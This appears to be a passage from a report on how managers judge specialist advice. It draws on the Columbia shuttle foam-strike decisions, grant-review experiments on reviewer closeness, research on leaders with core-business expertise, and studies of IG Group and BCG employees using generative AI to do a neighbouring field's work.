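On January 24, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the room of engineers that supported the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The team stressed that it did not know where the foam had hit and that the piece was hundreds of times larger than any in Crater's database. But it concluded that its analysis did not show a "safety-of-flight issue", NASA's term for a threat to the vehicle or crew.

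An hour later McCormack summarized this for Ham's meeting, without the team's charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool". He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the piece, where it hit and at what angle, but he did not pass on the doubts about Crater. He also did not tell the managers that the formula had predicted a hole right through the tile before the engineers adjusted the result.

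Ham asked whether this meant no catastrophic damage and perhaps a tile to replace, and McCormack agreed. When he said that a large area of tile might be missing, she asked what he meant, and then whether it would only be a repair issue. He said one confused sentence about the carbon panels, and nobody asked about them. Schomburg then said he thought there was no danger. People listening by telephone could not hear him, so Ham repeated it for them.

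The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam. On January 23, the day before the team presented its results, a flight director had e-mailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike in case a reporter asked, telling them there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

### Three requests for photographs

The engineers had wanted to see the wing rather than calculate what had happened to it. On January 17 Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined the launch film, asked Wayne Hale, a Shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, about getting military pictures of Columbia in orbit. On January 21 a manager at United Space Alliance, whose staff were on the Debris Assessment Team, also asked Austin about such pictures. The same afternoon the team agreed to make its own request, and its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed his managers in the engineering department. He warned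 that without better images the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

Hale and Austin both called the military, which began to plan. When Ham heard of this on January 22, she asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None of the managers knew of one, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham also worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its experiments, and according to someone's notes, she said that even if they saw damage, they couldn't do anything about it. Other managers said that earlier pictures had been poor. The Board pointed out that nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do, and it found no sign that anyone had asked.

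The team took the cancellation as a final answer to Rocha's request, although it was partly a response to Hale's. Another contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". Most members did not know what this meant and decided they could not claim one. Rocha drafted an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

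The Board later asked NASA to study what it could have done if it had known about the damage. NASA considered sending Atlantis to collect the crew and having the astronauts patch the wing. Atlantis would have run the same risk from falling foam. In NASA's scenario, photographs were inconclusive and a spacewalk found the hole, so photographs alone might not have been enough. But no manager looked into either option during the flight.

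### The foam test

After the accident, engineers working with the Board used a gas gun to fire blocks of foam at real carbon panels, at speeds close to that of the strike. One shot knocked a large hole in a panel. The Board found that the panels were much tougher than their specifications required, but that impacts like the one on Columbia could still break them, according to the findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now. Gordon and the others were right that the carbon was tough, but they overestimated the impact it could withstand.

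The Board also found that the damage varies greatly with the foam's mass, its orientation and where it lands, which makes it hard to predict by calculation. A carbon specialist therefore could not have given a confident answer in January 2003 without an inspection. The useful advice would have been that nobody knew how bad the damage was and that someone should look at the wing.

### Where the knowledge stopped

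In this report's terms, tiles were Schomburg's source field and the carbon panels were the target field. Somebody had to check that his knowledge of tiles also held for carbon before anyone used it as technical referred expertise. The managers did not know enough about carbon to check this, and Schomburg did not tell them that they should. His knowledge looked relevant because both materials were part of the heat shield and could be hit by the same foam.

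The managers were really judging the man. They had known him for some time, he was easy to reach, and he spoke from experience. This is close to domain-specific discrimination, by which a manager can learn that someone is honest and usually right, but not which subjects he is usually right about. A manager with some interactional expertise in carbon panels might have asked whether anyone had ever hit one with something this big. She could have asked this without calculating anything, and the answer would have been no.

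The most important limit on expertise was between small and large debris, for both tile and carbon. Schomburg had at least seen the damage from a few large pieces of foam on tiles, while Gordon, the carbon specialist, had no comparable case to go on. Finding the right specialist would therefore not have been enough without also asking him what cases his confidence was based on.

Ham could be skeptical in this way. On January 21 she reread NASA's argument for continuing to fly after the foam loss in October, and e-mailed her boss, Ron Dittemore, that it "was lousy then and still is". One of the argument's main points was that foam had never caused dangerous damage. Three days later, when Schomburg gave his opinion, she asked him to confirm that Shuttles had been hit by pieces of this size before. She saw the argument's weakness when thinking about the next launch, but accepted much the same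 argument for the Shuttle in orbit.

### Proof of danger

The Board found that managers required the engineers to prove that the strike had made Columbia unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was that engineers must prove that a flight is safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it was here. Crater had predicted a hole, the engineers had reasons to doubt that prediction, and nobody knew where the foam had hit. This evidence could not show whether the wing was sound or damaged, so the usual rule would have required someone to find out more, while the reversed rule required no action.

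The engineers also struggled to prove that they needed photographs, because the best evidence would have come from the photographs themselves. Any manager who cannot judge specialist work, and asks specialists to prove a danger, may take "we can't prove it" to mean "we don't think so".

In fairness to the managers, the usual rule is easier to apply on the ground, where they can refuse to launch. A Shuttle in orbit has to come down eventually, whether or not anyone can prove it is safe. But this affects only the decision to land, and was no reason to refuse the pictures, which would have used some fuel and taken a few hours from experiments.

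### Hindsight and the schedule

Hindsight makes it easy to be unfair to Ham. The engineers who wanted photographs were not predicting that Columbia would break up. The engineers reported no safety-of-flight issue. On January 26 Rocha spoke to two Boeing analysts, became more comfortable with the analysis and wrote to his managers that there was no threat to the landing. The next day a manager asked a group of engineers, including Rocha, whether they all agreed, and they did. Two landing-gear specialists were still worried, but about flat tires. The Board found that none of the engineers at their centers had considered that Columbia might break up.

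The Board member who led the group on decisions made during the flight told Aerospace America that transport accident investigators have a saying that finding the human error is only the beginning of an investigation. The Board likewise warned that replacing the people involved would not solve NASA's problems.

But some of the warnings were available at the time. The contractor's engineers classed the strike as outside past experience on the day they learned of it. When debris hit Atlantis in 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with a tile missing, and its commander thought a thick aluminum plate behind the gap might have been all that prevented a burn-through. In 1992 Atlantis came back with two gouges in a carbon panel, which NASA attributed to "most likely orbital debris". The danger is clearer in hindsight,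 which helps excuse the managers for expecting Columbia to land safely but not for deciding against looking for damage.

Schedule pressure is an alternative explanation. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by February 19, 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no spare time left. If managers had treated the foam as a danger, they would have had to delay the next flight, which Ham was helping to prepare. Most of her questions about the foam concerned that flight. The Board wrote that the deadline "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike. In *History As Cause* (2003), a later chapter of its report, the Board also held the White House and Congress partly responsible for the constraints on NASA.

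If the schedule was the main cause, a carbon specialist in Schomburg's place would have made little difference, because the managers would have listened to whoever reassured them. The Board found that they welcomed Schomburg's opinion and sought no others. But the schedule is a weaker explanation for the engineers' mistakes. They worked on the problem through a holiday weekend and wanted pictures, yet they still discounted Crater's prediction. Pressure may explain why managers stopped asking questions, but the answers they had were wrong because everyone's experience was limited.

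### What changed at NASA

The Board recommended that NASA arrange for the military to routinely photograph every Shuttle in orbit. This would lift the burden of proof from engineers, who would no longer have to show a "mandatory need" for images. The Board also recommended training in which the Mission Management Team practiced handling emergencies with many unknowns.

Other proposals concerned who could overrule the Shuttle's managers. Safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but raised no questions, and NASA's highest-ranking safety official had left the decision on photographs to the managers. The Board wanted an independent technical authority to control the Shuttle's specifications and any exceptions to them. *Organizational Structure*, part of a NASA review that applied the Board's findings to the whole agency, addressed the finding that the agency's safety and engineering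 organizations lacked authority and independence.

There is only weak evidence that specialists' doubts reached managers more easily after the accident. Before Shuttles flew again in 2005, a task group checked whether NASA had carried out the Board's recommendations. Seven of the group's members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) wrote in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time might give an impression of accomplishment that did not reflect the whole effort.

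Some of what kept the engineers quiet would be hard for any such group to check. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board that they had not pressed their concerns because they expected their peers and managers to ridicule them. An independent authority gives a worried engineer someone else to tell, but Rocha wrote an e-mail and chose not to send it.

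## Measuring closeness: grant reviewers and expert bosses

NASA's managers took advice about carbon panels from a tile expert, but one accident can't show how often advice from a neighboring field goes wrong. Grant review offers better evidence, because many scientists score the same proposals and some of them know the subject much better than others. Researchers have used these scores to measure how closeness to a field affects a person's judgment of it. Others have asked whether organizations do better under leaders who once did the organization's main work.

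### A grant competition with random reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school asked for short proposals on endocrine diseases, which affect the hormone system, and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists as evaluators and gave each a random batch of 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 pairings. About a third of the evaluators had published on endocrine disease, a third had only co-written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to the subject. They scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

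In ordinary grant review, specialists get the proposals nearest their own work, so a specialist's low marks might only mean that she received weak proposals. Boudreau and colleagues could compare different evaluators' marks for the same proposal, because about 14 evaluators at different distances from the topic marked each one.

They measured distance with the subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers, which come from a fixed list of about 26,600. A librarian labeled the proposals in the same way. Each proposal became a list of ones and zeros, one for each term, and each evaluator became a list of how many of her papers carried each term. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

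cos θ = (p · e) ÷ (|p| × |e|)

Here p is the proposal's list and e is the evaluator's. The top line multiplies the lists term by term and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' lengths. Suppose a proposal has two terms, insulin and obesity. An evaluator with three papers on insulin and four on obesity gets 7 ÷ (1.41 × 5), or 0.99, while one with three on insulin and four on kidney stones gets 0.42. Boudreau and colleagues ranked all the pairs from closest to most distant and converted the ranks to percentiles. The measure counts only publications, so it misses any interactional expertise an evaluator has in another field.

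Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease gave marks 0.37 points higher on average than those who had. On the finer measure, marks rose by 1.10 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. After adjusting for evaluators' generosity and proposals' strength, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.86 points, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2 to 1.5. That is about half the typical spread of marks after the same adjustments. Marks rose steadily with distance, with no unusual change when evaluator and proposal were very close.

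Boudreau and colleagues think a proposal's merits are easier to see than its faults, so people who know more find more to criticize. They tested two other explanations. If specialists were marking down their rivals, they should have been harshest on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, but they weren't. If outsiders were guessing, their marks should have varied more than specialists' marks, but they didn't. This is awkward for managers working outside their field, because an outsider's marks look as steady as a specialist's.

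The Scientist's *Tough Crowd* reported a similar pattern in a 2016 study by Stephen Gallo of the American Institute of Biological Sciences and coauthors. The harshest critiques often came from reviewers who knew the field best, although seniority and bias could also skew their evaluations.

Harsher reviewers are not necessarily more accurate. Nobody in the medical school experiment knew which proposals were best, and the researchers designed it so that they didn't need to know. They did compare the ranking by each proposal's closest evaluators with the ranking by the whole group, and a proposal's position differed by about 32 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50, so this is a large disagreement, though some of it must come from averaging fewer marks. When the researchers removed the quirks of individual evaluators, the specialists' ranking moved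 further from the group's, but only among the best proposals. They took this as a sign that specialists can see fine differences between good proposals, but the result would look much the same if the specialists shared a mistaken preference.

Like the managers Collins and Evans had in mind, the outsiders in this experiment had contributory expertise in a related science. They were accomplished researchers, and the evaluators as a whole had published an average of 101 papers. But the outsiders had only a proposal of about six pages to judge from and could not question anyone. The experiment therefore measures how a research background affects people's judgment before they have learned the specialists' language. The main effect was that they judged more leniently.

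Leniency does little harm if a director is equally far from everything she has to judge, because it raises all the marks together. It distorts her choices when she compares a proposal from her old field with one from a field she hardly knows, because she sees the faults of the first and misses those of the second. Sanders may have made this mistake when he turned down Ting's prizewinning experiment, which was in Sanders's own field, as the same old thing, though a single refusal is no evidence of a pattern.

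Boudreau and colleagues also found that distant evaluators did not score novel proposals more favorably than close ones did. They measured a proposal's novelty by pairing up its subject terms and counting the pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Using the 689 evaluations where they had enough information about the author, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel. Most of this gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals, and a modest amount of novelty was associated with higher scores. They couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have been worse.

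Directors usually hear from several specialists, who also hear from one another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other evaluators' scores. The experimenters varied how close the other evaluators' expertise was to each evaluator's own, but this made no measurable difference to whether evaluators changed their minds. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing better ones. A director who asks a panel for its agreed view may therefore get the view of its harshest member, who may not be the one who knows most.

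### Better informed and more biased

To test whether closer reviewers are also more accurate, a researcher needs later evidence of which projects were good. The economist Danielle Li used citations, the number of times other scientists refer to a piece of work. She studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, where committees of working scientists judge applications.

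The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) describes Li's approach. She looked for cases in which a committee member had cited the applicant's work, which suggests that the two work on closely related problems. She then compared the committees' decisions with the citations the projects later received.

Such a reviewer might help an applicant because he understands the work, or because he wants his own field to get more money. We can distinguish these motives by looking at which applicants he helps. Suppose, for illustration, that committees with no link to the applicants fund 20 percent of weak projects and 30 percent of strong ones. A linked reviewer with better information and no bias would widen this gap, perhaps to 15 and 35 percent, so weak applicants would do worse. A linked reviewer with a bias and no extra information would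 help everyone equally, perhaps raising the figures to 25 and 35 percent. A reviewer with both might produce 20 and 40 percent. A higher success rate for linked applicants is therefore not enough to tell information from bias. On a graph of funding rates against later citations, information makes the line steeper, while bias raises the whole line.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that evaluators are better informed about projects in their own area but also more biased, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association, she estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent.

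That is a small gain from expertise, and citations may overstate it. The scientists who later cite a project mostly work on that subject already, as does the linked reviewer. If he and his colleagues like an idea for bad reasons, he will fund it and they will cite it. Still, some scientists had told Li that the committees' scores had no relation to results, and her findings count against that.

Besides her concern about quality, Li warned that insiders who favor one another may put off students with no connections in the field, and a comparison of citations among existing applicants would not count the people who never applied.

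Closeness helped applicants at the NIH but hurt them at the medical school. Discussing this conflict, Boudreau and colleagues noted that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and debate them openly in committee, whereas their own evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals. The two studies also measured closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has already found her work useful, but one who shares a proposal's subject terms may think that everyone else working on the subject is wrong.

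The NIH reviewers could use domain-specific discrimination because they knew the applicants' reputations and earlier results. The medical school prevented this by hiding the names. Some of what the NIH's linked reviewers knew may have been about the applicant rather than the science. Li's result suggests that a manager from another field should listen to the people closest to a project about which version of it is best, but be more careful when they say their subject deserves the money.

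### Leaders who once did the work

Amanda Goodall, a management researcher, has collected evidence on whether leaders perform better if they have expert knowledge of their organization's main activity, or "core business". In *Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment*, Goodall and Pogrebna (2014) say that hiring panels should look for this knowledge first, then for management skill and leadership experience, which candidates also need.

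The idea began with universities. Goodall found that the higher a university stood in a world league table, the more citations its president's research had received. The obvious explanation for this correlation is that famous universities can hire famous scholars. She then followed 55 research universities and 157 presidents over nine years, and found that a president's lifetime citations were associated with the university's performance some years later. After she adjusted for other factors, citations explained 16 percent of the variation in performance. Because performance was measured after the citations, it is less likely that success simply attracted the scholar, but a distinguished scholar may also choose a university that is already improving.

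Goodall and two colleagues found something similar in 15 years of data on academic departments from 58 American institutions. The head's citations explained about 7.5 percent of the variation in a department's later productivity. The number and quality of the head's publications, considered apart from citations, did not predict later productivity.

A department head mostly judges people in her own discipline, but a university president who made her name in economics also oversees chemists and historians, and she has no contributory expertise in most of the university's fields. If her scholarship helps her run the university, much of the benefit must come from knowing what good research looks like in general, or from scholars' respect for her. The university study is therefore closer to a test of referred expertise than its description suggests, although Goodall did not design it as one.

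The evidence on hospitals is weaker. Higher-ranked American hospitals were more likely to have a doctor, rather than a professional manager, as chief executive, but the study compared them at only one point in time. Prestigious hospitals may prefer to appoint doctors, or may find it easier to attract doctors who can manage. Only about 4 percent of American hospital chief executives had medical training. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that hospitals also did better when more of their managers had clinical degrees.

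Formula 1 has a clearer measure of success. Goodall and Pogrebna used records from 1950 to 2011 to compare the principals who run the teams. A typical team employs about 400 people, and its principal usually sets long-term strategy, controls technical matters and has the final say on race tactics. The most successful principals were disproportionately former drivers, and those with the longest driving careers did best. *How to stay in pole position*, Goodall's short article on the research, reports that a team whose leader had ten years of competitive driving experience had a 16 percent higher chance of doing well in a race than one whose leader had none. The principal's driving experience predicted results better than the experience of the driver in the car.

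Nobody assigned principals to teams at random, so this too is a correlation, though based on six decades of results. Former drivers may be more attractive to sponsors, or more likely to get jobs with good teams.

The comparison between types of leader is harder for the theory to explain. Former drivers and mechanics outperformed qualified engineers as well as managers. An outsider might have guessed that a high-technology racing team's core business was engineering, and that engineers would judge a new gearbox better than drivers. If engineers had done best, it would have been easy to say that the theory predicted that. The theory needs a way to identify the core business before the results are known. Universities raise the same problem, because a president's main task could just as well be raising money.

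Goodall and two colleagues found a similar result in basketball. Among 68 coaches in the American professional league between 1996 and 2003, those who had been outstanding players tended to win more games, and the difference appeared within a coach's first year. But a coach judges the same kind of performance he used to give, so he hardly has to apply his expertise to a different kind of work.

### The boss who could do your job

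Organizations may also do better under expert leaders because people work better for them. In *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being*, Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. An earlier version of the study drew on several surveys. Among 1,600 British workers, those whose supervisor could competently do their job were more satisfied. Among 6,000 young American workers, those whose boss had worked up through the company or started it were more satisfied. Another set of surveys, covering 27,000 workers in total, also linked satisfaction to the supervisor's competence.

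Comparisons between workers can mislead because cheerful people may think better of their bosses. Artz and colleagues partly dealt with this by following the same people over time. Workers' well-being improved as their supervisors became more competent, even when the workers stayed in the same job and workplace. This removes the effect of a permanently cheerful temperament, but a good year at work could still make the boss look better. The result is still a correlation, though it is stronger evidence than the others.

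Contributory expertise is the ability to do the job oneself, which the directors in Collins and Sanders's paper lack by definition. Barish, for example, could not have replaced one of LIGO's laser specialists. If workers want a boss who could do their job, a director of many specialties will disappoint most of them and have to earn their respect in some other way.

### Google's eighth trait

Google reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In a study called Project Oxygen, its human resources analysts used performance reviews, employee surveys and interviews to look for what distinguished its best managers. In 2011 the company published a list of eight traits in order of importance. Being a good coach came first, followed by giving the team room to work. Technical skills that help a manager advise the team came last.

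Technical skill came eighth on Google's list, which contains only traits that its good managers had. The list therefore doesn't prove that managers needn't understand the work, though people often quote it as proof. Google also hired engineers to manage engineers, so few of its engineering managers could have been technically helpless. When nearly everyone in a group has enough of a skill, differences in that skill explain little about who does well. Height, for example, predicts little about success among professional basketball players, though it affects who joins the league. Artz and colleagues surveyed workers across many employers, where some bosses know the work well and others hardly know it at all, so differences in technical competence could explain more.

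An older study of research institutes, which Goodall and Pogrebna cite, compared some of the same traits and got the reverse order. Frank Andrews and George Farris reported in 1967 that a leader's technical ability predicted researchers' creative performance better than relations within the group, the researchers' freedom, or the leader's skill at motivating people. Research groups may depend more on a leader's technical judgment than software teams do, because a software team can run its program to see whether it works, while fewer people can tell whether an unfinished research idea will work.

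The studies also differ in their measures of success. Google relied heavily on what employees and superiors thought of a manager, Artz and colleagues used workers' satisfaction, and Goodall used the performance of whole organizations. None of them checked whether a manager's decisions about technical claims were right. Li came closest, but her subjects were reviewers, who don't have to manage the scientists they fund.

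Managing well and judging technical claims well are different skills, because some people have only one of them. Vogt was a good judge of other people's projects but couldn't run LIGO, while Sanders ran the plutonium inquiry without knowing any biology. A good manager can also make up for weak technical judgment by finding reliable specialists and letting them speak freely. But she still needs some judgment to know which specialist to ask, and being a good coach doesn't give her that.

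The two skills probably help each other. Specialists explain their doubts more readily to a boss who can follow the explanation, and a boss who listens well picks up their language faster. Performance data can't separate these effects. If universities improve under distinguished scholars, the scholars may be choosing better projects, or professors may be more willing to accept their decisions. The debate over scientist managers in big physics has the same problem. To separate the effects, researchers would have to test managers from near and distant fields on the same technical claims, some of them known to be false.

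## Employees using AI to do a neighbouring specialist's work

Experiments on employees who use AI partly provide such a test. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text or code on request. Someone from a distant field can use it to draft a specialist's work in minutes, but then has to decide whether the draft is any good.

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, studied this at IG Group, a British online trading company whose web analysts write articles about investing for its site. The 78 employees who took part were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists who didn't normally write articles, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, an account for Harvard Business School).

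### Three occupations write the same kind of article

Each participant did two tasks. The first was to plan an article by choosing its outline, keywords and main points, and the second was to write it. The researchers decided at random who could use IG's own AI tool. According to Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026), IG executives then graded the results from 1 to 5. The average grades were:

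| Group | Plan, without AI | Plan, with AI | Article, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 or 3.42 |

Rand gives the technologists' grade with AI as 3.42, while Harvard Business Review gives it as 3.38, and 3.42 without AI. Either way, they were about half a point behind the other groups, and AI made almost no difference to the quality of their articles.

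AI cut the average planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved time at the same rate, their articles were equally mediocre with AI but took a quarter of the time to write.

In planning, by contrast, AI nearly eliminated the technologists' 0.8-point deficit against the web analysts. All three groups with AI also outscored the web analysts who planned without it. Vendraminelli and colleagues use the term "GenAI wall" for the point at which AI can no longer close the gap between outsiders and specialists. At IG, only the technologists reached that point, and only when writing.

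The groups were small. If half of the web analysts got the tool, the other groups were compared with only six people. The near-tie between the marketers and the web analysts could therefore hide a real difference, although the technologists' half-point gap is harder to dismiss. Charter, a publication about work, also cautioned that the sample was very small and that the experiment covered only one set of marketing tasks.

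### What the technologists did to their drafts

The proposed explanation for the wall is "knowledge distance", or how far a person's own occupation is from the task. The marketers and web analysts shared a vocabulary about attracting readers and turning them into customers. Rand compares this to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can learn another more easily than the violin.

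The marketers had something close to interactional expertise. Olga Pirog, who was IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that they knew what good content looked like but had no experience of writing it. They could see what was wrong with the tool's drafts.

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports from the interviews that the technologists judged articles by the standards of technical documentation, which should be short, clear and direct. Bojinov also co-authored the experiment. Some technologists cut the "marketing spin", shortened articles below the length that search engines favor, and deleted the lines that invite readers to act. A data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing. This is technical referred expertise without interactional expertise, the same mistake that the bridge engineer made when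 she judged mudstone by its strength. Brevity suits a software manual, but nothing in the draft could have shown the technologists that it was a fault in a marketing article.

Accounts differ on what most technologists did. According to Harvard Business Review, many copied the tool's suggestions into their articles. Bojinov told Charter that people who don't understand an area perform "at the baseline of the model". He said they might catch blatant errors but generally can't improve the output.

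If most technologists pasted in the tool's draft unchanged, the draft alone would have scored about 3.4, and the marketers' editing added half a point. In that case, the technologists neither improved the draft nor harmed it. If most of them made the draft worse by editing it, it would have scored more than 3.4 had they left it alone. A grade for unedited drafts would show which happened, but none of the published accounts includes one.

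Planning may have needed less judgment than writing. Edward McFowland, another co-author, told Rand that planning follows a template, which suits the way technologists already work, while writing is less structured. A simpler explanation is that everybody handed in roughly what the tool suggested. This would be consistent with the three groups' plans scoring within 0.13 points of one another when they used AI. In that case, the technologists' good grades would show that the tool planned well, but not whether the technologists could have recognized a bad plan.

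The study randomized access to AI but could not randomize occupations, so the technologists may have been weaker writers in general or less interested in a task so far from their jobs. The interviews favor the distance explanation, since participants described specific edits that a marketer would not have made. Still, the study assigned distance by job, in only three steps, whereas the grant-review experiment measured it for every pair of evaluator and proposal.

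### Consultants try data science

An earlier and larger experiment had seemed more encouraging. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, asked employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to do data science, which most of them had never done. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants to use either GPT-4, which was ChatGPT's latest model at the time, or Google and programming websites. The 487 who finished made up the main sample. Forty-four of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark.

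Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write a Python program to clean and combine two data sets and find the five customers with the highest average. The statistics task was to check flawed AI output and interpret the results of statistical models. The prediction task was to use records of soccer matches to work out how predictable each match was. BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get the answer wrong on its own.

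On coding, consultants with ChatGPT scored 14 percentage points below the data scientists, a gap within the margin of error, while those without it scored 63 points below. On statistics, the gaps were 12 and 32 points. On prediction, the researchers measured how far each answer was from the data scientists' answers, with zero meaning a match. Consultants with ChatGPT averaged 0.26, still well short of a match, and those without it averaged 0.43.

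This looks inconsistent with IG, where outsiders at a similar distance gained almost nothing when they wrote. One reason is that BCG's data scientists worked without AI, while IG's experts also had it. Compared with experts working without AI, IG's technologists would have beaten the web analysts at planning, with 4.05 against 3.82. BCG's data scientists might have scored well above the consultants if they had used ChatGPT too.

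Mistakes were also easier to notice in some tasks than in others. A program with an error often stops or prints something absurd, and the consultants had detailed instructions for cleaning the data. An article with its best lines removed looks fine to the person who removed them. The prediction task was closer to writing an article because the consultants had to choose their own method, and a wide gap remained there too, even with AI.

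The consultants were also closer to data scientists than they might seem, because many cleaned data in Excel as part of their jobs. With ChatGPT, those who could already code came closest, finishing 5 points behind the data scientists on both coding and statistics. AI helped the least experienced consultants most on these tasks, but they started so far back that they still finished behind.

The gains did not last without the tool. After the experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked participants five technical questions, such as the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses, and told them not to use ChatGPT. Those who had worked with it did no better than those who hadn't. Three hours is too short to learn much data science, and the researchers say longer practice might have a different effect.

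BCG and OpenAI employees were among the paper's authors, and both companies stand to gain if AI turns out to make workers more flexible. But the test result is more believable because neither company would have wanted it. The larger worry is that GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, graded the open-ended answers. A data scientist validated its grades, but it may still have favored answers that consultants had written with ChatGPT's help.

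### What has changed since 2024

IG's AI team helped design its experiment in 2024, so both experiments used tools that are now old. Candelon and Bojinov accept that the wall will move as AI improves and advise companies to keep checking where it is. No one appears to have repeated either experiment with 2026 models. If a better model's unedited drafts were as good as a web analyst's articles, the wall at IG might disappear even if the technologists themselves did not change. They would then need judgment only to notice the occasional bad draft, which would be easier to miss.

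Newer research has mostly examined who benefits from using AI. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that people with less expertise often benefit more, partly because they have more room to improve, but that greater expertise may help entrepreneurs evaluate and adapt what AI produces. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on people's knowledge and skills, likewise distinguishes how well people perform with AI from the competence they retain.

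*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) found that researchers who worked across two fields valued AI more in the field they knew less well, which challenges the idea that AI users need expertise. Eighty percent of participants were highly confident in their main field, and about 27 percent were in their second. One participant found little new in AI's answers about operations management, her own subject, but said its answers about labor economics were educating her.

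The employees' reports are good evidence that AI helps people get started in an unfamiliar field. One participant said that knowing a thing existed made it possible to search for it. People can check this kind of help, since a search soon exposes a concept that doesn't exist. But the reports are weak evidence that the answers were right, because the people who found the answers most helpful were the least able to judge them.

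### From producing work to judging it

The participants at IG and BCG were producing work, whereas managers usually approve or reject other people's work. AI has narrowed this difference, because a technologist who starts from a finished draft spends most of his time deciding what to keep, much as a manager does. The IG result carries over to managers only if the technologists failed at this judgment rather than at writing. Pirog thought they did, and said they couldn't judge the AI's output because they lacked the foundations of marketing. The edits that Candelon and Bojinov describe fit her explanation, but the grades were for finished articles, so they reflect both judgment and writing.

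The comparison with managers also assumes that editing draws on the same knowledge as approving. But rejecting a draft is easier than repairing it, and people can often recognize good work they couldn't do, as the architect can with a tiled wall. The marketers could do this too. The difference between editing and approving would not have helped the technologists much, because someone who deletes an invitation to open an account as clutter would, as a manager, probably send back a good article and ask for the same cut.

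Unlike the technologists, managers can ask a web analyst what an odd sentence is for, and a director who stays for years learns the specialists' language. The writing phase with AI lasted 22 minutes on average. IG's result is therefore a better guide to a manager's first week in a new field than to her fifth year.

Who catches a fault also depends on the kind of fault. IG's graders looked at clarity and competent writing, but an investing article can have both and still contain a wrong calculation. A data scientist might well catch that error before a marketer did. Distance from the occupation would then be a poor guide to who can judge the work, because the technologists were far from the skill of writing for customers but perhaps better able than anyone else to check the calculations.

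### Outsiders who had to find the errors

BCG's statistics task comes closest to measuring whether outsiders can spot mistakes in AI output. Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants to work out what was wrong with a plan, of the kind ChatGPT might produce, for a model that predicts whether a couple will take out a mortgage. The consultants also interpreted graphs of a model's errors and calculated probabilities in a story about a missing delivery truck. They were not allowed to paste the questions into ChatGPT or Google.

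Consultants without ChatGPT scored 32 points below the data scientists, and even those who could code scored 21 points below. So people with a good general education, from a firm that analyzes businesses, were much worse than specialists at this kind of checking. With ChatGPT, they made up most of the difference. A manager could take this as a reason to have one AI system help her check another's work, though the consultants decided what to ask ChatGPT themselves.

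The score measures error-spotting imperfectly because it also includes the graphs and the probabilities. The consultants also knew they were being tested, whereas a manager reading an AI system's plan normally has no particular reason to suspect that a step is wrong. A better test would mix sound plans with flawed ones, so that someone who objected to everything would score badly.

Managers also have to decide which work to check, and experience with ChatGPT seems to have made the consultants worse at this. Wiles and colleagues asked them before and after the tasks how likely GPT-4 was to solve certain problems. Afterwards, those who had used it rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the others did on each of four problems it could not solve, such as finding the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had expected the opposite. The consultants may have trusted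 it with easy problems because they had just spent hours using it for help with harder ones.

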